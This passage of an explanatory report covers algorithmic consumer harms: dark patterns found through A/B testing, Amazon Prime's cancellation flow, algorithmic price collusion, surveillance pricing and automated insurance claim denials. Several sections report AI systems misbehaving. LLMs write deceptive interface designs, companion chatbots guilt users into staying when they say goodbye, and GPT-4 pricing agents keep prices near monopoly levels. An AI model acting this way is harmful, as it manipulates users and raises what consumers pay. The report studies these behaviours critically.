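Meta denies the states' allegations. At the Los Angeles trial, its lawyers attributed KGM's problems to her family life and other difficulties, while YouTube's lawyers denied that she was addicted to the platform. The jurors only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, not that the platforms were the main cause. They may have been right about KGM, but we can't infer from a verdict about one person how much platforms harm teenagers in general.

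The feed experiments also don't settle whether ranking harms users' well-being. Neither Stray and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found an effect, which counts against the claim that ranking causes depression. But both teams studied adults, and they changed which posts people saw without changing notifications or autoplay.

Meta also argues that rules for one company achieve little, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". This argument serves Meta's interests, since its rivals have not yet signed, but it is probably true. For the same reason, a platform that optimized less on its own would lose users to its rivals.

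Critics of the verdicts worry about free speech. They argue that nobody gets hooked on an endless feed of boring posts, so a complaint about design is really a complaint about content. In American law, Section 230 protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects editorial choices. So far, courts have not been very receptive to the critics' argument. PPC Land reports that the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not block the state's claims about Meta's design. In August, a federal judge ruled that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech.

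The US Supreme Court has not decided whether feeds that respond only to how users behave are protected expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's curation of posts under its own content rules as protected expression, but did not address those feeds. The more completely a platform leaves ranking to predicted engagement, the harder it is for the platform to claim that the result expresses an editor's judgement.

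## How does automated testing lead to manipulative design?

Platforms use experiments to settle many design choices, such as where a button goes, what colour it is and what happens when someone tries to leave. In an A/B test, a company shows random groups of users different versions of a product and compares a metric, such as the share of visitors who sign up. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the design.

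### How small gains add up

Suppose 5% of visitors to a page sign up for a subscription, and the company shows each of two versions to a million people. The standard error of the difference in sign-up rates is √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000,000), or about 0.03 percentage points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 0.06 points here. A rise from 5% to about 5.06% is therefore enough for a version to win the test, though no designer could spot an effect that small by watching people use the page.

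Small gains also compound. Fifty changes that each raise sign-ups by 0.5% raise them by 28% in total (1.005⁵⁰ ≈ 1.28). If 5% of visitors already sign up, each change adds only 0.025 percentage points, and a company would need nearly six million users per version to detect it, so mostly only very large firms can tune this finely. Some apparent gains will also be flukes. If a company tests 1,000 changes that do nothing, about 25 will look like statistically significant improvements.

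An ordinary A/B test keeps sending half the visitors to the worse version until it ends. A bandit algorithm shifts traffic to the winning version as results arrive. A simple one sends 90% of visitors to whichever version has done best so far and splits the rest evenly between the two, in case the early leader was lucky. If the two versions convert 5% and 6% of visitors, an even split of 100,000 people produces 5,500 sign-ups, while a bandit that has found the better version produces 5,950. After an A/B test, someone usually looks at the winner before launching it. A bandit removes that check because it has already shown the winner to most users.

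### Manipulation that nobody planned

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to choices they would not otherwise make. Some designers build them on purpose, but a test can also select one by accident. For example, a team could write twenty checkout pages in good faith, and the test could select one that happens to be easy to misread.

| | Clear page | Confusing page |
|---|---|---|
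| Visitors | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sign-ups | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| Sign-ups by mistake | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Sign-ups people wanted | 49,000 | 47,000 |

The company sees a 10% gain because it counts sign-ups but not mistakes. It then keeps the confusing page and bases the next round of variants on it, without anyone on the team ever having tried to trick a customer.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, work. They offered American adults an identity theft protection plan. Participants believed that their own money was at stake. The researchers never took any and explained the deception afterwards, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. One group could simply accept or decline the plan. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as an "accept" button marked as recommended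 and extra steps for declining. A third group saw aggressive ones, including further screens of warnings that they couldn't skip immediately.

In the control group, 11% accepted the plan, compared with 26% under the mild design and 42% under the aggressive one, according to slides by Strahilevitz (2022). Counting people who abandoned the experiment as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%. The aggressive design made people angry but the mild one did not, so a company that watched for complaints would probably have dropped only the aggressive one.

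Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles worked best in a second experiment, while urging people to act now had no effect. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found something similar when they varied the cookie banners people saw while browsing the web. Hiding the options behind an extra click had the largest effect, and purely visual tricks had smaller ones. But people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a company manipulated anyone.

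### Amazon Prime

The best-documented case concerns Prime, Amazon's paid membership. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, sued Amazon over it in 2023. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers. Customers could join with one or two clicks. From 2016, they had to leave through a process that Amazon called Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. It took at least six clicks on a computer, across four pages with fifteen options.

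Members who clicked "End Membership" saw a page about the benefits they had used, then a page of cheaper plans, and finally a page with five buttons, of which only the last cancelled the membership immediately. Most of the other links took members out of the process without cancelling.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) quotes internal Amazon documents. One gave Iliad's goal as improving the company's ability "to retain members who attempt to cancel". Another said that "customers sign up without knowing they did", and a third called this problem "an unspoken cancer". The FTC alleged that at a June 2019 meeting an executive told staff not to fix accidental sign-ups unless they could keep subscriber numbers up. One employee complained that colleagues congratulated each other for changing the colour of a headline but didn't notice that customers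 weren't being told what they were signing up for. According to an FTC trial lawyer cited in *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon* (2025), sign-ups dropped whenever Amazon stopped the practices, and the company quickly reversed the change.

Amazon surveyed people who cancelled, and many said they had joined by accident, so it is a poor example of unnoticed manipulation. The FTC's evidence suggests that the company measured regret but based its decisions on subscriber numbers. Adding a metric for harm achieves little if a bad result cannot stop a launch.

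Amazon disputed this picture. Several employees testified that few customers joined unintentionally, and the company produced evidence that people could easily find and complete the cancellation process. Amazon also argued that its designs met or exceeded industry standards (Fortune, 2025). That may well be true, but meeting those standards is not very reassuring if the rest of the industry tests its pages against the same metric.

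On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He left a jury to decide whether customers had consented and whether cancelling was simple, but Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, according to the FTC. It must also offer a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel by the same method they used to join.

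Amazon admitted no wrongdoing in the $2.5 billion settlement. Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members* points out that the company takes in that much in sales every 33 hours, but Prime's subscription fees are a fairer comparison. The FTC put those at $25 billion a year, so the settlement equaled about five weeks of fees. Amazon also took seven years to shorten Iliad, doing so in spring 2023 under pressure from regulators.

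### What AI adds

Amazon did all this without LLMs. LLMs change the supply of designs to test. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four LLMs write code for 15 common parts of an online shop, such as search panels and cancellation pages, without asking for deceptive designs. Of the 1,080 results, 55.8% contained at least one deceptive design. For pages that cancel a membership, the share was 81.9%. Across all components, it was 52.5% when the instructions named no particular interest and 68.3% when they listed business goals such as maximizing sales and minimizing abandoned shopping carts.

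Chen and colleagues defined deception broadly. More than a fifth of the deceptive elements they counted were colour choices, such as a red button meant to create urgency. They also didn't give human designers the same instructions, so the study can't show that LLMs are worse than people. It shows that a company's metrics can push a design towards manipulation before any customer has seen it. Steering the models away from manipulation was harder. When they were told to respect values such as privacy and informed consent, the share fell from 54.2% to 38.9% in a smaller sample, a difference that could be due to chance.

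Companies can also tailor a design to each customer. Amazon's sign-up page already varied with a customer's past behaviour and the contents of the cart, and an LLM could write a new sales pitch for every visitor. That would make dark patterns harder to prove, since a customer who complained might be the only person who had seen the page.

AI agents could also run the whole cycle of proposing a change, writing the code, launching the test, reading the result and starting again from the winner. The number of visitors would soon limit how much this speeds up testing. Testing 1,000 variants on a million people each would take a billion visitors. An agent could get around this by screening variants on simulated customers first. In the *Moloch's Bargain* experiment described earlier, simulated shoppers predicted quite well which sales pitches real people would prefer. But simulated customers would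 be less useful for predicting regret unless someone asked them about it.

### Chatbots that don't want to say goodbye

Chatbots can use dark patterns in conversation. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models released between 2022 and 2024 with 660 prompts and found dark patterns in 48% of the conversations. The rate was 77% for the category they call user retention, which covers attempts to befriend users in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. They wrote the prompts to provoke such behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative because they suggest that training matters. Averages ranged from 30% to 61%, and models from the same developer had similar scores.

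*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied apps that offer simulated friendship or romance. The researchers held short conversations on six popular apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side, and ended each one with a goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can do without them.

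The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to a goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 |
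| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role play | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 |

The last reply kept people in the chat for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral farewell. In a follow-up experiment, the reply made people more curious but did not increase their enjoyment.

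De Freitas and colleagues do not know why the apps behave this way. Developers may have asked for it, or training may have produced it without their knowledge. The second possibility would be similar to the example of the confusing checkout page, with a model's replies in place of the team's twenty designs.

### The case for testing

Testing removes bad designs as well as manipulative ones that fail. Most confusing forms, for example, lose customers. Without tests, a company would often choose whatever design its most senior manager liked. Some companies have also tested designs against metrics that take longer to measure but get worse when a design manipulates users.

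In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Ron Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. A company that optimized for either number would have kept the bug. Kohavi's team argued for measuring how often users returned instead.

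Google found a similar conflict between short-term and long-term revenue. In experiments described in *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) showed some users more advertisements than others for weeks, then gave everyone the same number and compared how often they clicked. People who had seen more or worse advertisements had learned to ignore them. Based on these results, Google halved the number of advertisements on mobile searches, expecting to gain revenue in the long run.

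These metrics work for search because an unhappy user can easily go elsewhere, but an unhappy subscriber may find it hard to cancel. Iliad was meant to improve retention, so a company that used retention to check for manipulation would have judged Iliad a success. A better check is whether people use what they pay for. The District Court noted evidence that many members who tried and failed to cancel used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days, and Amazon could have counted those members.

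Complaints and cancellations also don't reveal the subtlest tricks. In the companion-app experiments, a company tracking users' intention to quit would have dropped the messages that pleaded with users or grabbed at them. It would have kept the messages that promised one more thing, which held people longest but didn't make them want to quit any more than a neutral farewell did.

AI may give customers some help. *SusBench* (2025) cites work in which generative models corrected dark patterns on fairly simple websites as the user browsed. Chen and colleagues describe another experiment in which GPT-4o removed code linked to possible dark patterns in 45% of cases but sometimes added new ones.

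### What the law says

American law has no general ban on dark patterns. To act against them, the FTC uses its power over unfair or deceptive practices and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. For subscriptions that renew automatically, the Act requires sellers to disclose all important terms clearly before taking billing details, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A stricter FTC rule would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. California's privacy law goes further by not accepting consent obtained through dark patterns.

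The European Union's Digital Services Act bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces on online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, while other rules cover ordinary web shops. Since June 2026, companies that sell to EU consumers online have had to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract during the cooling-off period. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour. This ban could cover some manipulative designs that nobody intended, but only where significant harm is likely. A companion app that delays a goodbye by a minute probably doesn't pose that much risk.

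In the United States, intent still affects the penalties for breaking the rules. To obtain civil penalties under the 2010 Act, the FTC must show that a company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful. The FTC could draw on years of memos from uneasy employees in its case against Amazon. A company that uses AI agents to design and test its pages will have fewer such memos, but it may have a log of every version it tried and how each affected sign-ups.

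## How do pricing algorithms change what people pay?

Companies use software to tune prices, much as they do with checkout pages. Competition limits how far they can raise prices, because customers can buy elsewhere. Pricing software may weaken this limit in three ways. Rivals' programs may learn not to undercut each other, rivals may get price recommendations from the same program, and a seller may use personal data to charge each customer a different price.

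### Why sellers might not undercut each other

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 1 per unit. A hundred buyers will pay up to 2 and go to whichever shop is cheaper. If both shops charge 2, they split the buyers and each earns 50 per period. If one shop cuts its price to 1.9, it gets all the buyers and earns 90. But if the other shop then cuts its price to 1 and keeps it there, neither shop earns anything afterwards.

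Whether the cut pays depends on how much a shop values later profit. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to profit one period ahead. Holding the price at 2 is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + ... = 50/(1 − δ). The cut is worth 90. Holding the price is at least as good when 50/(1 − δ) ≥ 90, which requires δ to be at least 4/9, or about 0.44.

Faster repricing raises δ, the weight a shop gives to profit in the next pricing period, because that period comes sooner. It also means a rival can match a price cut within the hour, which leaves the shop that made the cut with very little gain. Suppose the shops change their prices once a year and give next year's profit a weight of 0.4, perhaps because they may not survive that long. Undercutting then pays. If they reprice every month, the same attitude to the future gives next month's profit a weight of about 0.93 (the twelfth root of 0.4),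 and undercutting no longer pays.

The high price isn't inevitable. If each shop expects the other to charge 1 whatever happens, neither can gain by charging more. Human sellers have often settled on the high price by talking to each other, which is a crime in the United States. In algorithmic collusion, pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement between the firms. American price-fixing law generally applies only when there is an agreement, so firms whose programs only react to each other's public prices may not be breaking the law.

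### Programs that learn by trial and error

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would find the high price on their own. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, here the prices both sellers charged last time, and each column is a price the program could charge now. The entry estimates the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the entry it used:

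new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly the program changes its estimates. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.9 and the old estimate is 400. The program earns 50 and arrives in a situation where its best estimate is 450. The term in brackets is 50 + 0.9 × 450 = 455, so the estimate rises to 405.5. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but early on it often picks one at random to see what happens.

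Calvano and colleagues let two such programs compete in a simulated market for similar but not identical products. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn roughly 50% more profit. The programs typically captured 70% to 90% of that extra profit. The share was about 85% in the main set-up, which had two sellers, and fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back over several periods. This looked like the retaliation in the example of the two shops.

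However, training took about 850,000 periods on average. That would take more than 2,300 years with daily repricing, and over a year and a half even with repricing every minute. The programs in the main experiment also used the same algorithm and trained against each other, which competing firms would rarely arrange.

Newer studies largely confirm the high prices but dispute the explanation. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment and tested the trained programs with learning switched off. They found that retaliation deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximizing seller would choose. More sensible cuts would have been profitable, but the programs never tried them.

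*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison that also points to error as a cause of higher prices. Programs settled on competitive prices when they were told after each period what every possible price would have earned, but those that were told only the result of the price they had charged made statistical mistakes and settled on higher ones. For example, a program might try a low price when its rival happens to be even cheaper, record a poor result, and rarely try that price again.

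Shoppers pay the same high price under either explanation, but if the cause is mistakes, better programs should compete harder. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will. It tested more advanced algorithms in the same kind of market, and in some runs they learned collusive prices much faster than Q-learning does. The high prices in those runs were not a mistake, because neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy alone.

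The objection about matched algorithms has also weakened. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), sellers estimate demand with a flawed model and then charge the price that looks best under it. Prices can end up above the competitive level even if the sellers' algorithms are not exactly synchronized and have no special settings.

### When a language model sets the price

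LLMs don't need the long training because their developers have already trained them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set both sellers' prices in a market like Calvano's. They told each model in plain language to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or saying that its rival was a computer. In each period, each model received up to 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and chose a price.

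The researchers ran the market 42 times for 300 periods each, equivalent to about ten months of daily pricing. In half the runs, they used a prompt warning the model not to undermine profitability. In the other half, they told it that a seller who undercuts a competitor will typically sell more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the first, and combined profits came close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write that first prompt without thinking of collusion.

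To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from early periods and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The models then set substantially higher prices. Avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation, since 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned one. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the high prices persist with GPT-5.2, and also when the two firms use different pricing agents.

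These experiments did not have human managers play the same game. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, which found that managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Managers with weaker skills undercut rivals more often, got into more price wars and earned less. If that finding is right, software may mainly bring the strategy of capable managers to firms whose managers would otherwise have started price wars, and those firms' customers would lose the lower prices.

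All of this takes place in very simple markets, usually with two sellers and no new competitors. Still, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department has already told companies not to blame their software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said in 2026, in a remark that Fish and colleagues quote.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing software widely around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals, because they could not see which stations had bought it.

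Gas stations without a local competitor did not earn higher margins after adopting pricing software, although software that merely predicted demand better should have helped them too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that where two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. An early version of the study put the rise at 28%. The margin is a small part of the price at the pump, so drivers' bills rose by a much smaller percentage.

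The margins rose gradually, as they would if the programs had to learn. The field evidence suggests that this learning takes a couple of years, which *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* describes as consistent with a 2019 study of collusion between human sellers. The software may therefore have been no quicker than people. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software, so some of those they counted as adopters may have changed their behaviour for other reasons.

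Prices can rise even without mutual restraint. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology than others, all sellers' prices go up. A slow seller has less reason to cut its price if it knows a faster rival will respond immediately.

### One adviser for many landlords

Rival sellers that all follow the same adviser can keep prices high without programs that learn not to undercut each other. In the example of the two shops, an adviser maximizing their combined profit would tell both to charge 2.

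RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to large American landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024. They alleged that the software recommended a rent for each flat using private data from competing landlords, such as the rents on signed leases and the number of empty flats. They also objected to features that made it easier for landlords to accept increases than decreases. The complaint quotes a RealPage executive on the "greater good in everybody succeeding".

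The software also shifted landlords' attention from occupancy to revenue. Heather Vogell of the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2022 that a large property company used to aim for 97% or 98% occupancy, but found that it made more money by raising rents and leaving more flats empty. Suppose a landlord with 100 flats fills 97 at $1,500 a month and collects $145,500. At $1,600 she fills 94 and collects $150,400. She gains from the increase only if nearby landlords raise their rents as well. If they don't, she might fill just 85 flats and collect $136,000. A developer of the software told ProPublica that human leasing agents had "too much empathy" compared with computer-generated pricing.

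There are two main estimates of the cost to tenants. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024) put it at an average of $70 a month in flats whose landlords used such software, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated about $25 a month. They also found that landlords with the software responded faster to the market, raising rents and accepting more empty flats in good times, and cutting rents and filling more flats in bad times. Better forecasting would therefore have caused some of the rent increases even without coordination, and researchers have to estimate how much.

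RealPage denied wrongdoing, and argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and that a shortage of housing was the real cause of high rents. In November 2025 it and the Justice Department proposed a settlement with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. Under its terms, RealPage must:

- stop using rivals' private data when it calculates a landlord's rents
- train its models only on private data that is at least a year old
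- avoid modelling local effects for any area smaller than a state
- remove or redesign features that held back price cuts or brought rivals' prices into line
- accept a court-appointed monitor.

The proposed settlement with the government came three years after ProPublica's report. Under it, the company can still recommend rents, and its programs can still react to rivals' public prices. In a separate case brought by tenants, a group of landlords agreed to pay more than $141 million.

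### A different price for each customer

Insurers and lenders have always charged some customers more than others, mostly because some cost more to serve. Surveillance pricing means using personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing, typically based on how much the seller thinks each will pay.

Charging different buyers different prices doesn't always hurt them. For example, suppose a single seller has a product that costs 1 to supply and 100 potential buyers, half of whom will pay up to 2 and half only up to 1.2. If it must set one price for everybody, it earns the most by charging 2, which brings a profit of 50 but turns away the second group. If it can tell the groups apart, it can also sell to the second group at 1.15. The seller gains, the second group gains a little, and nobody pays more than before.

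Now suppose the second group would pay up to 1.6. The seller's best single price is then 1.6, at which everyone buys and the seller earns 60. If the seller can tell the groups apart, it raises the price to 2 for the first group. Those 50 buyers pay 20 more in total, and no buyer gains anything.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) tested real personalised prices in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*. They worked with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, which charged employers to use it. The company randomly varied the price it showed to new customers, and the researchers used the results to predict how customers with different characteristics would respond. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers were better off than under the single price, but customers as a group were worse off.

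The single price in this comparison was the most profitable one, which was higher than what ZipRecruiter had been charging. The experiment showed that charging every customer that price would have raised profit by 55%. Most of the extra profit therefore came from testing how much the company could charge, and the rest from tailoring prices to customers.

Competition usually limits what a seller can do with personal data, but it may not protect everyone. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) cites a model by Rhodes and Zhou in which consumers can be worse off when only some firms can personalise prices than when all or none can. The FTC also interprets the limited research as suggesting that buyers become less likely to benefit from personalised pricing as the methods get more sophisticated.

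### How common is surveillance pricing?

In December 2025, the advocacy groups Groundwork Collaborative and Consumer Reports published an investigation of Instacart, an American grocery-delivery app. They had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the products appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs from one shop cost from $3.99 to $4.79. The highest price for a product was up to 23% above the lowest, and the total for a basket typically varied by about 7%.

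Instacart called the differences negligible and said they came from randomised A/B tests, not surveillance pricing, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More*. It ended the programme within days of the report, while the FTC was investigating. If Instacart did assign prices at random, this wasn't surveillance pricing, because a random price doesn't depend on who the customer is. But random tests were also ZipRecruiter's first step towards personalised prices. To personalise prices, a company that has run such tests only needs to compare the results with what it knows about each customer.

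Public evidence of wider use is limited, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), which mentions two cases. Supporters of a ban in New York City cited a whistleblower who claimed that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. In 2025 a San Francisco news outlet found that hotel sites quoted its reporter more for the same New York rooms than they quoted someone who appeared to be in Phoenix.

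Accounts of even the most frequently cited example disagree about where prices were lower. In Kim's *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (2026), the retailer Target's app offers a television for $499 inside a shop and $599 in the car park. Smalley describes a $5 million settlement that Target paid in 2022 over claims that its app showed lower prices in the car park than inside. In both accounts, the price depends on the customer's location, which is personal data but a crude guide to how much someone will pay.

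Several companies deny the practice outright. Delta Air Lines says it has never used, tested or planned fares that target individuals with personal data, according to Durbin's *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (2026). JetBlue says all customers have access to the same fares, and Walmart says it doesn't set prices by income, shopping history or willingness to pay. Target's denial is narrower. It says it does not use personal information to *raise* prices according to who customers are, where they live or when they shop. A shop that starts with a high price and gives selected customers a discount can produce the same price differences without raising anyone's price.

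Customers can't easily check such statements, because each sees only one price. They would have to compare prices with each other, as the Instacart volunteers did, or have their own AI agents do it.

### Bans and disclosure rules

American lawmakers are banning surveillance pricing without waiting for better evidence. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have passed bans, and Seattle's became law in October 2026. On 12 November the New York City Council voted 44–5 to prohibit the practice online and in shops. The city could fine a company up to $1,000 per violation. The bill allows genuine discounts, including loyalty programmes and reduced prices for students and veterans. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, but EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* noted that the bill still needed his signature.

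New York State already requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In June 2026 its legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would stop businesses from using data such as browsing history, income and real-time location to set individual prices. They could still use algorithms that change the price for everyone, as WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by mid-November and has until 31 December to decide. Legislators removed a provision that would have let consumers sue, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026). Smalley reports that advocates fear Hochul could weaken the bill further, because New York governors can negotiate or make changes to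 a bill as they sign it.

The FTC has no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, so it is relying on its general power over unfair and deceptive conduct. Its draft policy, published on 19 August 2026, is based on the idea that shoppers expect a displayed price to be the same for everyone. Where that expectation is reasonable, a seller should clearly disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis, and with what kinds of data. A notice might state that the price reflects the seller's estimate of what the customer will pay, based on previous purchases from the same account. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted 2–0 to approve the draft for public comment.

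Disclosure helps customers who can shop elsewhere or hide their data, but it does much less for someone with a nearly dead phone who needs a ride home. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, the Center for American Progress argues that the FTC should also limit harmful uses of personal data and give people control over how sellers use it. A ban on personalised pricing could prevent sellers from offering lower prices that attract poorer buyers. New York City's exception for discounts reduces this risk, but companies may try to relabel personalised prices as discounts.

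The FTC admits in its draft that the extent of personalised pricing is "not well understood". On 28 October it ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. James (2026) points out in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the orders are part of a study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Each company has 45 days to reply after receiving its order, so answers are due around mid-December. The FTC also wants to know whether ride-hailing and delivery companies use drivers' phone usage, or their record of accepting jobs, to decide how little to offer them.

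## What happens when health insurers automate claim denials?

Software can also help a company pay out less. American health insurers are the best-documented example, because they decide on coverage for millions of treatments a year and patients can appeal denials.

An insurer can refuse to pay at two points. Under prior authorisation, a doctor needs the insurer's approval before treatment. In claim review, the insurer decides after treatment whether to pay the bill. Either way, it can refuse on the grounds that the treatment is not "medically necessary". The patient or doctor can then appeal to the insurer and, if that fails, usually to an independent reviewer.

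Medicare, the government's insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, comes in two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors for each service and has rarely required prior authorisation. In 2023 it required this for less than 1% of Part B spending, which covers doctors' and outpatient services, according to Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care.

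News reports often call any software that health insurers use "AI", but the programs work in different ways. A rule-based program applies rules that people wrote. A statistical program uses past cases to estimate a number, such as how many days a patient will spend in a nursing home. An LLM can read a patient's file and write a reasoned letter about it.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose patients appeal 10% of denials and win 80% of those appeals. The insurer then pays 8% of the denied claims and keeps the money for the other 92%. Denying a claim of size V is profitable when 0.92V is greater than the review cost, r. At $30 per review, denials are profitable only for claims above about $33. If software cuts the review cost to $0.50, that threshold falls to about $0.54. Medical need affects this calculation only through appeals, so it has little influence when few patients appeal.

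The sketch leaves out several things that reduce the insurer's gain. Appeals take staff time. If each one costs the insurer $100, the $0.54 threshold rises to about $11. Regulators can impose penalties, and customers can leave, although employers choose the insurer for most working Americans. Insurers must also spend at least 80% or 85% of most premiums on care and quality improvement, or refund the difference. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, so the savings go to the employer first. But the sketch also ignores doctors who stop requesting a treatment because they expect a refusal, which saves the insurer the cost of the review as well as the treatment.

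### Cigna's list

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had reduced the cost of denying claims. A nurse and then a doctor used to review each doubtful claim, which could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna paid many small claims without reviewing them. More than a decade ago, a team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for each illness. The resulting system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), flags claims that don't match the list, and company doctors sign the denials in batches.

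In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test and considered adding it to the list. Its staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Denying those claims by hand would probably have cost more than it saved. Cigna acknowledged in an internal presentation that the change would "create a negative customer experience", but added the test anyway. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

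Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after he received a $350 bill for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the patient has already had the treatment. Muney argues that the system merely made it cheap to identify claims that Cigna always had the right to deny. That defence is reasonable where the list is right, but it does not cover patients with a good reason for an unusual test, since nobody opens their files before the denial.

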